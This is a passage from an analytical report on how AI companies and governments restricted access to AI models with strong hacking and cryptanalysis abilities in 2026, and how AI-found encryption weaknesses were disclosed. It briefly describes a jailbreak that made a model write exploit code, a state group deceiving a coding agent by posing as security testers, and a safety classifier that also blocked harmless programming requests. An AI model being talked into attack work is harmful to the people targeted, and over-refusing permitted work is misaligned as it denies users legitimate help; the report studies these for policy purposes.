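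After a customer is approved, an administrator must still switch on the looser safeguards for particular people or projects, and even then the model refuses some requests. OpenAI lets approved customers test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into products for their own customers.

The company needs records of what people ask in order to notice misuse. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, a change that it said had real drawbacks. A log of the weaknesses that a bank's engineers asked about would be useful to anyone planning to rob the bank, so a company that monitors its users more closely also has more sensitive data to protect.

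Withdrawing access is much easier than recovering a stolen file. OpenAI can cut off individuals whose accounts no longer meet its security rules, and reconsiders them only after they verify their identity again. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, it also withdrew Daybreak Blue access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to reapply. But withdrawal only stops new requests, so a user who has already obtained a working attack keeps it.

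### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it wanted software makers to have time to prepare before such abilities spread (Willison, 2026). It gave the model to roughly 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Amazon, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Partners paid $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote, but Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits to cover their use.

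Anthropic chose the first partners because they build or maintain software that the internet and other essential services depend on, so that one repair would protect many people. In June it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

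Partners searched their own software and repaired the flaws they found. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. For most of the flaws it found, Anthropic or an outside security firm had to reproduce the problem, judge its severity, check whether a fix already existed and write to the maintainers. Anthropic's policy is to publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

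Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The open-source scan shows that getting from a suspected flaw to a fix takes a lot of human work.

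| Open-source flaws, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws the model identified were real, but it overrated the severity of many. The 530 reports include some that maintainers asked to receive before anyone had checked them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

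### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how the company then added further tiers for people willing to show that they worked in defence. Trusted Access is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers above ordinary use. These were the rules in late November 2026:

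| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Intended work | Reviewing and repairing code | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking fixes | Authorised attack tests, research into new flaws |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Normal refusals | Normal refusals, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
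| GPT-6.2 Astra | Normal refusals | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue users get looser safeguards on GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval. Other Blue users get the same refusals from Astra as the general public and have to switch to GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna for sensitive work. OpenAI says it is trying to extend the looser safeguards to them. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated Critical, has the strictest conditions. An organisation needs approval for that model specifically and has to make its staff sign in through one central system. By default, it can reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface only from approved internet addresses.

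### Narrow and wide access

After Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI opened Trusted Access to vetted federal, state and local government bodies. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that OpenAI did not think it should be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that Baker wanted to help everyone who needed cyber defence, not only the biggest and richest companies. Anthropic replied that a slower approach was needed to restrain an arms race between hackers and defenders.

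OpenAI still reviews each application and considers, among other things, whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A contract doesn't guarantee admission, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the strongest security tools. Its wider scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, already removes some safeguards on its other models for security professionals. The two companies therefore differ mainly over how quickly to admit people and how capable a model to give them.

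Access to the strongest models is worth most to people who maintain widely used code. A local government office runs software that others wrote, so it can install updates, correct bad settings and investigate break-ins, but it can't repair an operating system. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that AI-run attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which a local office can fix without a frontier model. This reasoning supports Anthropic's choice of whom to admit first. It also supports OpenAI's wider tier, provided most of its members use models that would do less damage if misused.

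### A leak on the first day

A small group in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, reportedly began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that member's access and guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The group had used the model continuously, though not for attacks, and could still reach it when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Meanwhile, CISA, the agency that helps defend American civilian networks, reportedly had no access to the model (Tech Brew, 2026).

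David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, thought the leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Conjecture's formula for secrets supports his view. If 2,000 people can use a model and each is 99.9% likely to keep others out, the chance that all of them do is about 14%. For 8,000 people it is about 0.03%. The 99.9% figure is only illustrative, but the calculation suggests that a programme of Glasswing's size can't rely on every user to keep others out. It also has to detect unauthorised users quickly and remove them. In this case they apparently stayed for two weeks.

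Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access to the model. That doesn't follow, since the group had a contractor's access and an intelligence service might not. But if a rival state had used the model from the start, the defenders would never have had a lead over that state.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement took effect immediately and applied both inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

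Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The administration said publicly that hostile users might jailbreak the models. Its evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Another reported reason, according to Homeland Security Newswire, was that unauthorised people had used restricted models.

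Anthropic tested the Amazon method and found that several less capable models, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the attack code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government and Amazon could check the claim, and both reviewed the evidence with the company.

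The government relented in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

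In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. The classifier flagged harmless programming requests more often too, so some defenders got a less useful model than before.

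OpenAI came under similar pressure and, at the government's request, limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI was no longer the only one deciding who got access, but the government's involvement didn't widen access. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have also let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Christopher Padilla, who once ran American export controls, was glad that the order had ended but wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that such episodes show the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

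### Identity, nationality and purpose

The June order required Anthropic to know its users' citizenship, which most online services never collect. A payment card or internet address may suggest where customers are, but neither reveals their citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality. A company with 200 corporate partners could ask each one to check its staff, but checking hundreds of millions of ordinary users would be harder.

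Nationality is also a poor way to judge who is dangerous. An American can jailbreak a model or lend out an account. The order also shut out foreign engineers who were working to secure Anthropic's systems. The government accepted part of this point on 26 June, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

A keeper mainly needs to know what people intend to do with the model, and they can lie about it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state group. The group got a Claude coding agent to cooperate by posing as defensive security testers, then used it against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the hands-on work. Checking an applicant's employer and past work would make this deception harder, and so would a rule that users may test only named systems. But a real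 security company can employ a spy, and a user with permission to test one copy of a program can use any flaws they find against everyone else's copies.

Hardware keys make it difficult for a thief with a stolen password to use an approved account, or for a reseller to share one widely. They don't stop the approved person from misusing the account.

### Countries that depend on a foreign keeper

The export order came ten days after Anthropic had announced partners in more than 15 countries. When the government let Mythos 5 return in June, American organisations got it first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for partners abroad when Fable 5 came back. A keeper choosing by potential harm would give early access to a foreign power company whose failure would affect millions, but an export order can make that company one of the last to get access because of its nationality.

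Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to leading models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that events in June showed a foreign government could remove it without notice. Commentators they cite believed this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to a running model, rather than on shipments of chips or transfers of weights. Customers usually had no contractual remedy, because the supplier was obeying the law. At first, the US order made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight, and some European lawmakers called the US power to cut off access a "kill switch".

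Countries have built their own systems to avoid this kind of dependence before. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it afterwards. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and China built BeiDou. An independent AI developer would be harder to sustain than a navigation system. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year, and say that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for them.

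Most countries will therefore have to settle for partial protection. They can negotiate guarantees of access, pool money with their neighbours, and keep copies of open-weight models on their own computers. An open model keeps working whatever a foreign government orders, but it may be much less capable. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 reached the most serious outcome on none of the 41 tasks that required exploiting a browser flaw, while the best closed models reached it on an average of about 20. The closed models had their outer safeguards switched off, so a foreign customer with ordinary access would see a smaller difference. The test also measured the ability to attack, and a model that can't build an exploit may still find bugs worth fixing. China could also stop publishing its best models, leaving countries that rely on them with ageing copies.

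Guarantees from the United States would be more reliable if it limited its own power to break them, for instance by promising allies notice and time to move to another model. A promise with an exception for national security would not have protected allies from the June order, which was issued on national security grounds.

### Whether repairs keep ahead

Restricting a model gives defenders time, which helps only if they repair flaws before attackers get a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. The early end of that forecast was December 2026. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months.

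The first open-source figures were not encouraging. From its checks so far, Anthropic projected that the scan had already turned up nearly 3,900 flaws that really were high or critical. If maintainers had fixed all 75 in the six and a half weeks after Glasswing began, they were fixing about 50 a month, and the whole list would take them

3,900 / 50 = 78 months

or six and a half years. To finish in six months, they would have to work 13 times as fast. The early rate is probably too low, because most of the 90-day periods had not run out and Anthropic may have missed fixes that maintainers made without an announcement. But some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly, and the model was still finding new flaws.

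Businesses repaired their own code faster. In three weeks, they used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. These flaws may have been less serious, but the contrast suggests that too few people have the time and authority to change the code. Giving more outsiders a powerful model for finding flaws would add to the maintainers' backlog.

A long queue of software fixes led to disruptions in the autumn. The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reports that discoveries of software flaws had doubled in a year, partly because of AI, and that models could write working attacks within hours. When researchers disclosed weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, some operators, including governments, took their sites offline because they didn't think they could update in time.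 In November, an internal communications system at the National Security Agency failed while staff were urgently installing fixes for a flaw found with heavy AI assistance. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) calls this the only recent American outage with an explicit public link to AI. Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase attributed their own outages to other causes.

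Experts disagree about how much damage attackers will do. Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity writer, claims in a post reproduced in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* that attackers now exploit flaws an average of seven days before a fix exists. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, thinks AI mostly finds exotic bugs that are hard to exploit. If he is right, the number of unfixed flaws overstates the danger, and maintainers can safely fix many of them later.

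Restricting a model can be worthwhile even if defenders never fix every flaw it finds. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws from the first day, so each serious flaw that a partner fixed before rivals caught up was a gain. The benefit is smallest for old equipment that nobody maintains, which may still be unrepaired after six months of secrecy.

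Homeland Security Newswire argues for giving these tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too. That would make sense if flaws could be fixed as fast as they were found, but in 2026 they couldn't, so funding maintainers would probably have protected more people than approving more users. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. The US government was cutting back on the same kind of work. CISA had lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, and the administration had also proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's programmes.

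## Holding a dangerous discovery while defenders prepare

Anthropic told the maintainers of open-source software about the flaws it found under Project Glasswing before it told the public. Security specialists call this coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to the people who can repair it, then waits for an agreed period while they write a fix and users install it before publishing the details. Without a deadline, a company could keep the flaw secret forever and would have little reason to repair it, and somebody else might find it in the meantime.

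The procedure relies on someone being responsible for the faulty product. A company that discovers its new model can help design a pathogen has no software maintainer to notify. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is just as hard to handle this way, because it could affect thousands of products at once.

### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a similar system for dangerous abilities in AI models. AI developers, independent researchers and others would report the abilities they found, in some cases because the law required it. A coordinator, a US government office chosen by Congress, would sort the reports and pass the important ones to defenders. These would mainly be government agencies organised into working groups, each with a lead agency, but AI companies and the owners of large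 data centres would also act on the reports. The system was meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the information became public.

In one example, a developer learns before release that its model is good at hacking. The coordinator's warning lets the government and the developers use the same skill to protect critical infrastructure. In another, someone improves a free biological design tool so much that it becomes useful for designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, so the government tracks progress in the field and gradually develops countermeasures.

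Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague. Developers might report everything to avoid being punished for silence, which would overwhelm the coordinator, or withhold a report because they feared the law wouldn't protect it. O'Brien and colleagues also found that no agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers, such as models that deceive people. The coordinator would need strong security because its files would amount to a list of the most dangerous things AI can do.

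By late 2026, AI companies were making such reports to the US government, apparently by agreement. The reports concerned cryptography, where defenders need far longer than the 90 days Anthropic usually allows for a software flaw.

### Why a broken cipher has no quick fix

Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, a widely used system, relies on multiplication. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method can recover primes of the size used in practice from their product in a reasonable time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which also protects much of the internet's traffic, relies on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so the US standards institute NIST has approved post-quantum methods to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

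Wayner (2021), in *What's next for encryption if the RSA algorithm is broken?*, described what would happen if the replacements were needed quickly. Claus Schnorr, a respected cryptographer, had just released a paper claiming that his method "destroys the RSA cryptosystem". People who tried the method on test numbers couldn't make it work. But Wayner pointed out that if Schnorr had been right, every bank, browser and router that used RSA would have had to switch to a different system, which could have taken years. A few lines of new code would not have been enough, and no company would have been responsible for repairing RSA.

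Anthropic had an easier case in the summer of 2026. Its Mythos Preview model, working with a human researcher, found a mathematical shortcut in HAWK, a post-quantum signature method that NIST was considering. CyberScoop reported that the shortcut halved HAWK's effective key strength. According to qtonicquantum's newsletter article *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and agreed with them on when to publish. Anthropic published on 28 July, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later. Coordinated disclosure was simple here because the designers were easy to identify and nobody had to replace anything.

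The same July report described a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard method for encrypting stored data. Claude took about a week to develop the attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. A keeper may therefore have to guard a result for weeks before knowing whether it is correct.

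### Anthropic's lattice result

Anthropic's next discovery concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Some questions about a lattice, such as which point is closest to a given position, are extremely hard to answer. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards depend on such problems being hard: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

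Anthropic privately shared its findings with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. It published four papers on 30 November. The main result is a method by which a quantum computer could solve some lattice problems faster than anyone had thought possible, though only for lattices much larger than those in use. The computation the attack requires grows more slowly with lattice size than that of older methods, but at the sizes used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack requires far more computation than they do.

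Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, said the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the two standards. 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is a 302-digit number, far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which has about 80 digits.

Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's security, though it was now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the other three papers made cryptographers more confident in a slower alternative. Anthropic also shared its findings with the US government, which is one reason people later confused them with the undisclosed discoveries.

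### The undisclosed discoveries

On 2 December the NSA, which protects American government systems and breaks foreign codes, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It named no company or algorithm. It called the discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, a "significant threat", and told everyone who runs or supplies US national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster.

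The accompanying advice was mostly familiar. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) lists six steps, beginning with an inventory of where an organisation uses cryptography. Organisations should then update their internet connections, certificates and software, and monitor equipment they cannot upgrade. The NSA was especially concerned about devices with a signature-checking method built in at the factory, because owners may have to replace them entirely.

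The same day, the NSA joined CISA and the White House's cyber office in a calmer statement. They had consulted the companies and concluded that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but not immediate. The different tone may also reflect the audience. Military and intelligence systems hold information that must stay secret for decades, so their owners have more to fear from a threat that develops slowly than most companies do.

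Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement supporting a faster move to NIST's standards. Cloudflare carries a large share of the world's web traffic. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, went further than the statement in a post quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He said the company couldn't yet give all the details.

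A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's advisory concerned a different discovery from those in the lattice papers, according to the version of the story in Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not say which companies had made the disclosures. Many readers assumed that the NSA was reacting to the lattice papers, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the advisory as a response to them.

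On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to say whether the threat involved quantum computers and referred journalists to the NSA on who had made the discovery. He spoke of one discovery, but the NSA had written of several, so his statements may not apply to all of them.

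| Claim | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies reported weaknesses in some cryptography now in use | Confirmed by the US government |
| At least one discovery is new, valid and separate from the lattice result | Confirmed by the NCSC |
| Cloudflare received a private briefing | Confirmed by its chief executive |
| The discoveries concern RSA or elliptic curves | Inferred from the advice to move to post-quantum methods |
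| An attack would work without a quantum computer | Speculation; the NCSC declined to say |
| An AI company can break the RSA keys in common use | Rumour, with no public evidence |
| Particular companies made the discoveries | Not officially confirmed |

Whoever made the discoveries has to keep them from thieves as well as from the public. Limits on outgoing data don't protect a method that may fit on a few pages. A likely thief is an intelligence agency, which SL3, the security level that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly reached or nearly reached, isn't designed to stop. Copies held by the governments and companies that received briefings need the same protection.

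### The review group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group consists of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It became widely known on 29 November, when Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to its website. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) names Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT among the members. The group says it advises on "how to disclose a break, communicate with those affected, and plan for cryptographic resilience".

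No government or company appears to have appointed the group. Metz writes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that the cryptographers started it themselves, and the members say they serve in a personal capacity. Weis said it was "not an Anthropic group", although Anthropic had shown several members its results in advance. The group's website launched with no explanation of how the group would choose cases, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority, according to CyberScoop reporting repeated in The Free Press Journal's *Not An Anthropic Group*.

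The group released an assessment of Anthropic's papers on the day they were published. It said the attack fell "far short of compromising the current NIST standards", but expected researchers to improve it. The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes further advice, including to choose the strongest version of a standard that each application can support and to combine methods based on different mathematics. An attacker has to break both methods in such a hybrid to read a message. This is a sensible precaution when one AI company has weakened confidence in the new methods and it or others have found problems with something already in use.

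The group knows the subject as well as anyone, but some of its members have a stake in the answers. IBM helped develop both standards the group was assessing, and Lyubashevsky, who co-wrote the assessment, leads IBM's cryptography research group. Other members have ties to cryptocurrency businesses. These ties mattered little for the lattice result, because the papers were public and any cryptographer could check the group's conclusions. The group's assessment doesn't cover the undisclosed discoveries. If the group is asked to review such discoveries, outsiders will have to rely on its judgement, and it will need clear rules on conflicts of interest, who may see a result and how long members must keep it secret.

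American cryptographers tried a more official arrangement around 1981. University researchers had begun publishing strong ciphers in the 1970s, and the NSA feared that foreign governments would use them. A study group set up by the American Council on Education, a body representing universities, recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the researchers could refuse. George Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought such restraints would damage research. The government had briefly placed a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978.

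A 1989 case showed that the scheme could fail even when a paper's owner cooperated, because the NSA had no control over others who had read the paper. Xerox sent the NSA a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, which described new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. A reviewer then passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer activist, who put it on the internet.

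In 1981 the reviewer was an intelligence agency whose work was made harder by strong ciphers, and most of the papers would have made the public safer. The review group has no interest in weak encryption, and it reviews attacks, where there is a better case for delaying publication. But it has no more power than the agency had. It depends on companies to bring it their results, and they can ignore its advice.

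The companies also took their undisclosed discoveries to the NSA, which could in principle use them to read foreign messages. Some mathematicians had suspected this before the warning. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, quoted in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*, thought AI companies were probably hiding cryptographic results or selling them to the government. There is no public evidence of sales. The NSA also urged everyone to upgrade, which makes it less likely that it mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses, though it could still use them against anyone slow to upgrade.

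### How long the secret has to last

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once a way to break the encryption exists. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Michele Mosca, a Canadian specialist in quantum computing, devised a simple test for whether data are in danger. They are at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the owner needs to change to safe encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old kind.

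Suppose a foreign ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years. The NCSC wants organisations to finish their most urgent encryption changes by the start of 2031, about four years after the December warning. A message sent just before the ministry switches would have to stay secret until 2041, so the ministry is at risk if anyone breaks the old encryption within 14 years of the warning. Switching within two years would shorten that period to 12 years. The new encryption can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded.

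Some information needs to stay secret only briefly. A one-time code that approves a payment is worthless minutes later, so *x* is almost zero and the bank only has to switch methods before the old one is broken. The built-in signatures that worry the NSA have no secret to protect, but their *y* can be very large. If a factory control system checks its software updates with an old method and will run for another 15 years, an attacker who breaks the method in year ten could feed it false updates for the last five.

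The inequality treats *z* as a known number, but a keeper can only estimate when someone else will make the same discovery. One way is to assume that others rediscover the result at a steady average rate of *r* times a year. The chance that somebody has done so by time *t* is then

P = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

At a rate of 0.5, or once every two years on average, the chance is 63% after two years.

| Rediscoveries a year (*r*) | Within six months | Within two years | Within four years |
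|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 63% | 86% |
| 1 | 39% | 86% | 98% |

Nobody knows the rate for undisclosed discoveries. Cryptographers had been free to attack HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review before Claude found the shortcut, so the rate can be low when only people are looking. AI companies use similar methods on similar problems, so they may well find the same things. OpenAI and Anthropic presented proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a major conjecture about the limits of calculation, at almost the same time, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), a Russian news article. One coincidence can't establish the rate, but it is a reason to plan for a rate closer to 1 than to 0.1.

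The steady rate of rediscovery is also a simplification, because the rate should rise as more organisations get capable models, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If the discovery took an enormous amount of computation or a great deal of expert guidance, others will need longer than that lag to repeat it. Theft adds to the risk. If the rate of rediscovery is 0.5 a year and the rate of theft is 0.1, the combined rate is 0.6, and the chance that the secret is out after two years rises from 63% to 70%.

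A keeper may not notice when someone else rediscovers the weakness. An academic would probably publish or report it, but an intelligence service would use it quietly. The keeper could then spend years guarding a secret that its most dangerous rival already had.

Full migration to post-quantum cryptography takes longer than any plausible period of secrecy. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the White House budget office has told federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, and to move most remaining systems by 2035. Private companies may be further behind. Shachar Hirshberg, who runs the security company Artemis, told gHale that 95% of the certificates his company sees at its customers still use RSA with 2,048-bit keys, and none are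 post-quantum. Secrecy can protect the systems that change first, so the order in which organisations upgrade matters a great deal.

### How a warning gives the secret away

Defenders won't spend money on an urgent upgrade unless someone tells them it is urgent, but attackers who hear the warning also learn that there is something to find. In the rediscovery formula, the chance that somebody repeats the discovery before a system is safe depends on the rate of rediscovery multiplied by the time the upgrade takes. A warning therefore reduces the danger to that system only if it shortens the upgrade by a larger factor than it raises the rate of rediscovery.

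Suppose that without a warning, the rediscovery rate would be 0.2 a year and the upgrade would take eight years. Multiplying the two gives 1.6, which means an 80% chance of rediscovery before the upgrade is finished. If a warning halves the upgrade time to four years but raises the rate to 0.3 by encouraging others to look, the product falls to 1.2 and the chance to 70%. If the warning halves the time but doubles the rate to 0.4, the chance stays at 80%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a keeper is clearly better off if its warning reveals little and speeds up defenders a lot than if it does the reverse.

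The NSA revealed as little as it could by repeating its existing advice. Its rules already required new equipment for national security systems to support quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. Outsiders still began to work out what had happened within hours. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, noticed that the NSA was still recommending lattice methods. In a post quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), he suggested that either a lab had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack RSA or elliptic curves, or the NSA was worried about the lattice result. The next day the NCSC said the lattice result was a separate matter, which appeared to rule out his second explanation and leave the first.

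The inference is weaker than it looks, because the NSA would have given the same advice if an AI had merely reduced the resources needed for a future quantum attack on RSA. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a public paper of 23 November had done this with the help of AI. The discovery might also affect only some uses of an algorithm. But an intelligence agency with good mathematicians doesn't need certainty to benefit from the public advice, which points to two problems that deserve its time.

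The lattice result leaked in the same indirect way, and this time someone guessed correctly. MIT held a workshop on lattices on 17 November, the day after Anthropic shared its findings. When the review group's website appeared, the AI writer Andrew Curran connected it to the workshop and suggested that Claude had made an advance against lattices that fell short of a practical attack. CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped* reported his guess before the papers came out. An organiser then made matters worse by renaming a workshop session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", as The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* describes.

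Most other guesses were badly wrong. On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who once worked at OpenAI, blogged that he had heard many rumours of an efficient method for factoring large numbers, which might break RSA. He said he didn't know how much to believe them. He later struck out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. On 28 November an app developer claimed to have heard that an AI company had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same "from a few people". Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claims. The largest related feat made public was much smaller. In September Weis had used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of chips.

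False rumours give a keeper some cover by sending attackers in the wrong direction, but they also cause harm. Bitcoin fell on the rumours, according to Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026), although the lattice result had no bearing on the signatures that protect it. Metz reports that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid speculation about what it had found. Other things may have moved both prices. Still, a publicly traded keeper can profit from a frightening rumour it has not corrected, and anyone it briefs in confidence could be tempted to trade on what they know.

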